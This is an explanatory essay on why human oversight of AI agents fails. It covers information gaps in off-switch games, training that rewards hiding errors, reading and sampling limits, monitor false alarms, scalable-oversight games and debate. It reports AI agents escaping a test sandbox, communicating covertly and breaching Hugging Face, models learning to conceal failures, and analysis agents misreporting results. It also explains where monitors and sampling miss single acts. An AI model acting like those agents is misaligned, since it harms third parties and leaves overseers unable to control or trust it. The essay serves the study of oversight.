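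The assistant can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve the action or switch the assistant off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, and only she knows which. Acting at once and switching off both yield 0 on average. Waiting yields an average of 5, because she approves the action only when it is good, so the assistant waits. But this result assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows.

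### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption. In this version, chance picks a state of the world, and the human and the AI each see only part of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off, and if it waits, the human decides. Both receive the same payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI obtains code for the job from another AI agent. The code is equally likely to be "legacy" code, which works only on version 1.0, or "modern" code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which it has. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one. Running the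 code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, the human doesn't know whether approving would bring +3 or −5. The average is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, approving brings −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she approves. Across the four equally likely cases, the payoffs are 0, 0, −1 and +5, which average 1.

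The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The payoffs are +3, 0, −1 and +5, which average 7/4. The improvement comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which works, but the human would have refused it because she couldn't tell it from modern code. This is the best the pair can do, and the AI acts without permission half the time.

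The AI in this game bypasses the human because it wants what she wants and knows something she doesn't. LaCroix is right that an information gap can cause trouble between parties with identical aims. If both knew everything, their average payoff would be 2, so the gap lowers their payoff even when they play perfectly. Rauba and colleagues are also right on their own terms, since truthful reports would solve the problem if they were complete. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the human without lowering the payoff. The AI in this game could do that with a single word, while the bakery's agent would have to pass on three years of emails and logs.

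A developer could still require the AI to ask every time, which would keep the human in charge but lower the average payoff from 7/4 to 1. The game shows that strict deference can substantially reduce the payoff even with a perfectly loyal system, but it doesn't show that developers are powerless.

### When better information reduces deference

It seems natural to restore the human's role by telling her more. Garber and colleagues show that this can have the opposite effect. In a variant of the game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 with equal probability, and the AI has code of type A or type B:

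| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, the AI asks the human half as often when she is better informed. If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to ask every time and for her to approve only on version 2.0, which yields an average of 1. If she sees the whole number, she could approve code B on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0, but only if she knew that the code was B. The AI can let her know by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. This yields an average of 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI kept asking about both.

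The human and the AI earn more on average, but the human no longer has a say over code A, which does damage on version 1.1. In some games, the AI can also defer less when it has less information or a slightly better way to communicate. In one constructed example, a single extra message makes the AI go from always asking to almost never asking.

These results also assume that the human draws the right conclusion from a request. If she ignores what the request implies, telling her more about the state of the world can lower the payoff, so an AI that shared her goals could have a reason to show her less.

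The game lasts one round, asking carries no penalty, the human is fully rational, and both sides know the rules and play the best possible strategy. Real training may not produce such strategies. The payoff may also leave out things people care about, so the best-scoring plan may not be the one they want. Garber and colleagues prove that their surprising cases exist, but do not show how often they occur in practice. The bakery's owner should not assume that more information will always give her more control, but she also has no reason to expect that it will generally give her less.

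### Information missing on both sides

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) modelled a simpler exchange in which the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026) added private information on both sides, so that only the human knows what she values and only the AI knows whether its proposal is sound.

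In one of Tong's examples, a chief executive without technical training supervises an AI coding agent. The agent proposes to restructure the company's login software. It has read the code and knows the change will expose a timing fault that will make logins sometimes fail when many people use the system. The executive can't see this, and the agent doesn't know whether she cares more about reliability or speed.

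She would lose 840 from a faulty change and gain 430 from a sound one. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the change is faulty, so her expected gain from letting it through is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or +49. She would therefore let it through, and would intervene only if she put the chance of a fault above about 34%. If she treats a request for approval as routine, she would approve the change when asked too. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the agent doesn't ask, and the faulty change goes ahead.

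The outcome improves if the executive and the agent both understand that the agent asks only when it knows of a fault. When it asks, she can infer that something is wrong, and she stops the change. Even if the agent sees only a 50% chance that she would object to the fault, this arrangement gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96, per proposal on average. Her initial estimate of the risk no longer affects whether the agent should ask.

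The arrangement works only while requests are informative. If the agent asked about every change, she would learn nothing from a request and would go back to approving based on her original estimate. The same is true of an owner who has to approve every payment. Requiring approval for everything may therefore protect an owner less than requiring it for a few actions that she knows to take seriously.

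Over repeated rounds, the executive can also learn from results, but she learns by suffering the failures. Learning takes longer if she starts out more trusting or if bad changes look much like good ones to her. Alternatively, the agent can make a first request even though she will ignore it, so that she takes the next one seriously.

In the model, the agent can't withdraw its proposal or write "this will break the logins". A real coding agent that shared the executive's aims could do either, although it might withdraw a change she would have accepted for the sake of speed. Tong's exact results also depend on her being able only to approve or reject, and the payoffs are invented for illustration. The model shows how an approval step can fail between well-meaning parties, but it is not evidence of how often real approval steps fail.

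### Training on what people can see

The off-switch games assume that the AI already shares the human's goal. Training has to produce that goal, often from people's ratings of the system's work, and raters may see only part of that work. In 2017, people rating a simulated robot hand misread its movements. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what such training rewards.

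In the first example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error in the log or hide it. When the log shows nothing about an installation, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 because nobody will fix it, and no attempt 0. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure will value the log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. That is better than the −5 for an error message, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The incentive would reverse if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five in six.

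Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The system scores better by making people overestimate its work, whether or not it intends to deceive. The opposite fault is "overjustification", where the system gives up real performance to stop people underestimating it. They compare such a system to a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan what comes next. An assistant trained by sceptical raters may likewise fill its logs with unwanted detail.

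Lang and colleagues' main theorem compares the behaviour that earns the best ratings with the behaviour that is truly best. If the top-rated behaviour is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour would not earn top ratings, then the top-rated behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes that raters estimate the expected value of what they can't see, and that the larger the apparent difference between two results, the more reliably raters prefer the better-looking one. Lang and colleagues admit that real people do not reason this way, but they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

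A developer who knew what raters could see and what they believed about the rest could correct for the raters' limited view. In tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training led to the wrong action in all four set-ups, while the corrected method led to the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck.

Even perfect knowledge of the rater is sometimes not enough. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so no number of ratings can show how much people would mind the hiding. Developers can reduce the problem by paying for some ratings from people who see everything. The theorem doesn't measure how large the problem is in commercial models, but Lang and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which training on ratings from people who had only a partial view, or were short of time, produced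 deceptive behaviour.

### When the overseer is more capable

An information gap can make oversight fail even when the overseer is more capable than the system. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a capable overseer who rewards a weaker system for its output. The rewards encourage good work only if the overseer can estimate the output's value about as well as the system can. She may be unable to do this because the system may have produced the output using reasoning that did not occur to her.

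Suppose the system solves a Sudoku-like puzzle that has many valid solutions, then hands in only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of her solutions don't match the fragment, so she can't tell whether it belongs to a complete solution. The system can prove that it does by showing her the whole grid.

Pictures that might contain hidden messages are harder to judge. If the overseer can't distinguish a clean picture from one with a hidden message, she has to give both the same reward. A commenter on the page points out that a short proof can show that a picture contains a message, but no short proof can show that it is clean.

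These are thought experiments, and Arbital doesn't estimate how much real work resembles them. One proposed remedy is to let the overseer see the system's thinking as well as its output, but she must then understand the system well enough to interpret that thinking. The bakery's agent presents both kinds of problem. It can show that an invoice is genuine by producing the order and the delivery note, but it has no comparable document to show that its 300 overnight changes are free of hidden faults.

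## How speed, numbers and computing power outrun human attention

Even if the bakery's freelancer could recognise every fault in the 300 overnight changes, he would still need time to read them. A person reads at about the same speed whether overseeing one AI agent or ten thousand, while a developer can run more agents by paying for more computing power. This makes the resource gap easier to quantify than the information and capability gaps.

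### How long it would take to read everything

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at the same time and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 worked throughout, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about 100 years of running day and night. The true figure may be lower because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem during the run.

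AI models write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, and that a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 250 words a minute, for 2,000 working hours a year. Then:

- 880,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 tokens = 158 billion tokens
- 158 billion tokens ÷ 20,000 an hour = 7.9 million hours of reading
- 7.9 million hours ÷ 2,000 = about 4,000 person-years

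OpenAI's own count was about 130 billion tokens, or 41 a second for each agent, which lowers the estimate to 3,250 person-years. The assumed reading speed affects the estimate much more. People can read a novel at 250 words a minute, but few could follow new mathematics at a tenth of that speed.

| Text to read | Tokens read per hour | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 158 billion tokens (estimate) | 20,000 | 3,960 |
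| 130 billion tokens (OpenAI's count) | 20,000 | 3,250 |
| 130 billion tokens, skimmed | 60,000 | 1,080 |
| 130 billion tokens, studied closely | 2,000 | 32,500 |
| 1% of 130 billion tokens | 20,000 | 33 |

Following the agents live would be harder still. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 an hour, enough to occupy nine readers. Ten thousand such agents would occupy 90,000 readers at all times.

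Paying people to read the agents' output would also cost far more than generating it. Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. The agents ran on an internal model whose real cost is unknown. A person who earns $50 an hour and reads 20,000 tokens an hour costs $2,500 per million tokens, 50 times as much.

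Overseers don't have to read everything. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem sent one another 2.7 million messages, and someone who spent ten seconds on each would finish in under four person-years. OpenAI's staff used an AI tool to consolidate the most useful insights from each group of agents, then passed these on to other groups. To judge the theorem, they could rely on a computer check of the finished proof, which took another 17 hours to prepare and run. But that check covers only the proof, so it doesn't show an overseer what else 10,000 agents did in 88 hours.

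The same arithmetic applies on a small scale. If ten copies of the bakery's agent work for eight hours overnight at 50 tokens a second each, they write 14.4 million tokens. The freelancer would need 90 working days to read them all, or 20 to review only the 300 resulting changes. He works for the bakery one day a week, so reading one night's output would take him about 21 months.

### Reading a sample

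An overseer who can't read everything can read a random sample. Suppose she reads a share p of the records, and k of them show something bad. She has a 1 − p chance of missing any particular bad record, and a (1 − p)^k chance of missing them all. The probability that she catches at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If she reads 0.1% of the records, she has about a 10% chance of catching a habit that appears in 100 of them, and a 0.1% chance of catching something that happened once. The table gives the chances for larger samples and how long each would take to read for the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run.

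| Share read | Bad act in 1 record | In 100 records | In 3,000 records | Person-years of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 95% | 3 |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | 33 |
| 3% | 3% | 95% | almost 100% | 98 |

So sampling works well for finding habits. A habit of slightly overpaying for flour, for example, will turn up in a modest sample before it costs very much. Sampling works very badly for finding a single act, because she would need to read 95% of the records to have a 95% chance of catching it. Yet one act can be enough to do serious harm, such as a payment that empties the bakery's account.

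The formula holds only if the overseer recognises every bad record she reads. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of catching the habit with a 0.1% sample falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. The formula also requires the bad acts to be spread over separate records. If one agent out of 10,000 commits all 100 of them, and she samples by picking whole agents to follow, her chance falls to 0.1%.

The bakery's owner can improve the odds by checking riskier records more closely. She could read every payment above $5,000 and 1% of the rest, which would catch any large theft with little extra work. But she has to know beforehand which kinds of action are dangerous, and she may not know that about the overnight changes to the web shop's code.

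### Monitors and false alarms

Developers increasingly use other AI models, called monitors, to read the records of AI agents and flag suspicious ones for people to review. A monitor can read every record, so people only have to read the ones it flags. Its developer can add computing power as the number of agents grows.

Even a very accurate monitor can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. This gives 1,000 false alarms a day. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour days to review them all.

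Suppose also that ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor catches nine. Then fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of actions correctly. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

The company could make the monitor less sensitive. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 100 false alarms a day, which two or three reviewers could handle. But a less sensitive monitor will usually miss more harmful actions, and this one might then catch only five of the ten. The company could instead have a second model recheck the alerts, which helps most when the two models make unrelated mistakes.

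OpenAI's experience suggests that the number of alerts can be manageable. Ellis (2026) reported in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that a monitor had read tens of millions of records from the company's internal coding agents over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts that required human review, or about seven a day, and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate attempts to test the system.

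A low number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI acknowledged it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor misses in open-ended, real-world use. Part of the difficulty is that counting the misses would require finding them some other way. Developers can plant known examples of bad behaviour and count how many the monitor catches, but this measures performance only on the kinds of behaviour they thought to plant.

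Monitors can also respond late. OpenAI offers monitoring to outside developers who build on its models. Its *Misalignment monitoring* documentation explains that the monitor reviews an agent's work as it runs and can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem, but the agent doesn't wait for a verdict before each step. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions, so people still have to do some of the checking.

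### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, described a more general limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety concerns a regulator, such as an overseer, who tries to keep results steady despite disturbances. "Variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. If different disturbances lead to different results under any one response by the regulator, then the number of different results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

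Suppose the bakery's agent may overprice a cake by any whole number of dollars from $1 to $6, and the owner has three discount buttons, for $1, $3 and $5. She can fully correct errors of $1, $3 and $5, but errors of $2, $4 and $6 leave the cake $1 too expensive. Six disturbances and three responses therefore give two possible results. Watching more closely or working longer hours wouldn't help her, because she needs six buttons to correct every price exactly.

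The law seems to support pessimism about constraining AI. A system that can do many things can also go wrong in many ways, and an overseer with few remedies can't correct them all. Adding remedies helps, but she would have to keep adding them as the system became more capable.

The shop's owner can respond by limiting what the system is able to do. If the shop's software rejects any price more than $3 above the list price, only three errors remain, and buttons for $1, $2 and $3 correct them all. If the software doesn't let the system change the price, she needs no buttons. Permission systems for AI agents use the same idea, but withholding access makes an agent less useful.

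Ashby's law applies only if the same response to different disturbances gives different results, a condition that many real overseers can avoid. If the owner takes the cake off sale, the result is the same whether the price was $1 or $6 too high. One crude response can deal with any number of errors, provided that the owner notices something is wrong and can accept losing the sale. The law limits how precisely a weaker overseer can correct a system, but it doesn't imply that she can't stop it.

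### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

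OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced a security tool's alert to activity from a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on July 7. By the next day, agents were again communicating and reaching the internet.

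The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed a security breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation, which found evidence on July 20 that OpenAI's own agents were involved. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. About eight weeks had passed since the first warning. The agents, by contrast, had needed less than 13 hours to go from a foothold on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

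People saw the warnings in May, June and early July, so the amount of material to read doesn't explain this delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a company that missed some signs and failed to act on others. The staff who saw the warnings did not understand what they meant together. OpenAI says that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July, even though another team had seen such messages in May. More reviewers would not have helped much without a rule that required someone to pass the observation on and someone else to stop the test.

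Automated monitoring might have helped. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it has since put in place would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but this incident is easier to detect in hindsight than the next one will be when it happens. In its retrospective review, OpenAI tuned the monitors to recognise the behaviour it had just discovered, and if the deployed version was tuned in the same way, the estimate is too optimistic. Staff also might not have stopped the test after an alert, since they had looked into a similar one in June and let the test continue.

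OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and the most severe alerts now page them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A responder who is unsure therefore no longer has to make the case for stopping.

A large group of agents can still do a lot in half an hour. At 50 tokens a second, 10,000 agents write 900 million tokens in 30 minutes, which would take one person more than 22 years to read. Responders will have to decide from short extracts and summaries. Pausing by default suits this situation because responders can stop the agents without first understanding everything they did. But it also means that every unresolved false alarm interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI is building tools that would end a test automatically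 if nobody answers the page.

These measures use computing power that could otherwise go to training. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. A developer can narrow the resource gap this way for as long as it is willing to divert computing power, but doing so does not speed up the people who answer the alerts.

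### Six days to examine 1,300 transcripts

The outside investigation shows how the resource gap affects people who arrive after the event is over. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away.

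The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the investigators had each read for ten hours a day at 20,000 tokens an hour, in six days they would together have covered 3.6 million tokens, roughly the length of one long transcript.

So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. They say that a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without this help.

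But the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could not fully check either. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and once described plainly deceptive conduct without making the deception clear. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they have less confidence in their findings than they would for a simpler incident that people could examine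 by hand.

Random sampling, however, helped the investigators estimate how much evidence they were missing. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much larger set, and a new sample of 100 messages indicated that the agents in that set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

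A sample of 100 was enough because the investigators were looking for a large gap, but it would almost certainly have missed a single unusually harmful act among more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also used AI to search the transcripts for attempts to deceive people, and found only relatively weak examples. They caution that much stronger ones could exist, especially if these occurred only a few times.

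### Approval fatigue and lost skills

People's attention gets worse as their workload grows, which the calculations so far leave out. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) bring together research on how this happens and argue that current ways of building and deploying AI agents wear down the human abilities that oversight depends on. Two of the three work at Hugging Face.

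The user of an AI agent has to oversee it while trying to get a job done, so each request for permission is an interruption. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. It is made worse because people tend to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong, and are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

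A request can also be harder to judge than it appears, because the user has to know the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time and usually work well.

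Asking an overseer for more approvals can make her less effective, because she gets tired. Suppose the bakery's agent makes 200 payments a day, ten of them bad. If the owner has to approve all 200, she glances at each and catches three of the bad ones, or 30%. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest payments, which include six of the bad ones, she has time to check them properly and catches 90% of those six, or about five. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the agent choosing the right 20 payments. But in Tong's model, too, requests for approval protected the overseer only if they were rare enough to be informative.

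Skills also fade over months. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation." The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to take over when they have to. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents. Programmers who no longer write the code know it less well and struggle to find even simple faults. People who learn a job alongside an AI agent may never gain the knowledge needed to correct the agent.

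Mitchell and colleagues also see a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve poor work and training on their feedback reinforces it in later models. Unlike the raters in Lang and colleagues' analysis, these users have the evidence available but no longer look at it closely.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. The research on automation goes back decades, but much of it concerns other kinds of system. The evidence on AI agents is newer and includes programmers' accounts of their own experience. Overall, the evidence is stronger for the claim that attention and skill decline than for any estimate of how fast they decline or how many agents one person can oversee.

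Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that treat attention as a limited resource. Developers can build in pauses at the most important decisions and design screens that help users catch up when they have lost track. Employers can train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them before it sets in and keep them in practice at the work itself. These measures take up some of the time that the agents save. They are also easier for a large company than for a small one, since the bakery's owner has nobody to take over when she gets tired.

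## Checking work that one could not have done

Rest and practice can restore an overseer's attention, but they won't teach the bakery's freelancer foreign sales tax. If the agent is better at the work than he is, he needs a way to check a tax routine that he could not have written. He could judge it with help from other AI systems, or the agent could supply a proof for a simple program to check. Both approaches depend on work being easier to check than to produce.

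Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, because the smallest factor is 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. But if the answer is that 8,053 is prime, there are no factors to multiply. Someone who knows only how to divide has to try 24 primes to check it, which is as much work as finding the answer.

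Much of what an overseer wants to know resembles the claim about 8,053. A tax routine can produce a hundred correct bills and still have a fault that a single wrong bill would reveal. Checking also gets harder when the overseer can't see the result directly. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one operator's experience with a single software platform. Testing changes on a copy worked well for behaviour the operator could observe. The clearest failures concerned backups, monitoring and automated recovery, which the operator knew about only through reports from other software.

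### Rating overseers against systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances fall as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between a system that tries to get away with something and an overseer that tries to stop it, with language models on both sides. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is G and the system's is H, the overseer should win with probability

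1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 1/2 probability of winning. With a 400-point deficit, her probability is 1/(1 + 10), so she wins about 1 time in 11. With an 800-point deficit, she wins 1 time in 101.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To see how that skill depends on general ability, Engels and colleagues compared them with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected that models below some level of general ability couldn't play the game properly, and that above it skill would rise steadily until a model played so well that more ability added nothing. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore mean a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

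They studied four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program, and another inspects the code.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor, while a third narrates the story and decides who won.

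Greater general ability helped the overseers more than their opponents in three of the games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable opponents did hardly any better than weaker ones. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the opponents more than the overseers. More capable models planted faults more successfully, mainly because their faults were more likely to work. Working faults from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker ones.

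A developer may be able to bridge the gap in stages, with a trusted model supervising one slightly stronger than itself, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 1 time in 101. Two steps of 400 points do slightly worse, succeeding 1/11 × 1/11 of the time, or 1 in 121. But if the task gives the overseer an 800-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds half the time, while four steps of 200 points succeed about 97% of the time each, or 88% together. Supervision in stages therefore helps when the task already favours the overseer.

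Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate how often the best number of stages would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while players who moved at random in the other games would almost never win.

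All four figures are projections from single games, since nobody ran the supervision in stages. The models were also instructed to misbehave, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might play quite differently. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of the planted faults would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The differences between the games are more useful, because they suggest that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

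### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a form of oversight. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker model judges which is right, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent would find the flaw in it and show it to the judge.

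*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to some software, and a second system objects that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system defends the function by tracing what it does step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a shared library. The dispute comes down to which version of the library the company uses, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

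If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, 20 rounds narrow a million steps to one, and 30 rounds narrow a billion to one. The judge's work therefore grows far more slowly than the work under dispute. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) derives a similar result for the number of questions a judge has to answer. But its proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether real models would debate as efficiently is an open question.

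Debate also rewards debaters only for the qualities it tests. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can answer honestly and follow the rules but still disclose information they should have kept private.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a serious weakness of debate, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, even though neither can find it.

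For example, suppose a number of several hundred digits is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody has published a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater says the number is prime. It splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which, so it has a one in ten chance of challenging the right one. If the dishonest debater splits that range into ten again, and then does so once more, the honest debater has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim in all three rounds. The judge will therefore almost always see an argument that survives every challenge.

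Arguments of this kind arose naturally in Barnes's experiments. One earlier remedy was to make debaters write out their entire argument in a form that people can judge, but this gives up most of the savings in effort that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the second debater's task. In their version, a "prover" breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an "estimator" states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It earns a reward only if it is right, in proportion to the estimate's error. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim a person can judge directly.

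In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't tell which claim is false either, so it will usually pick a true one, where the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover splits that claim in the same way, the next error will be about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from everyone, including itself.

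Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can match any dishonest prover, on average, with comparable computing power. An honest prover can always win if it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 × 5%, or 20%, however the errors are linked. An argument with 20 steps that must all hold is much more fragile, because a 5% doubt about each step can add up to 20 × 5%, or 100%, doubt about the conclusion.

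The method rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, because it cannot tell them from false ones with a well-hidden flaw. This is a reasonable choice for safety, but it excludes a lot of careful reasoning, including most mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof. The estimator may also have to do a lot of work. The upper limit on that work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so real debates would have to split claims into very few parts at a time.

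The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three of the current authors found the error, which was in the definition of stability. Even experts can miss a faulty definition in the first round of checking.

### What experiments on debate have found

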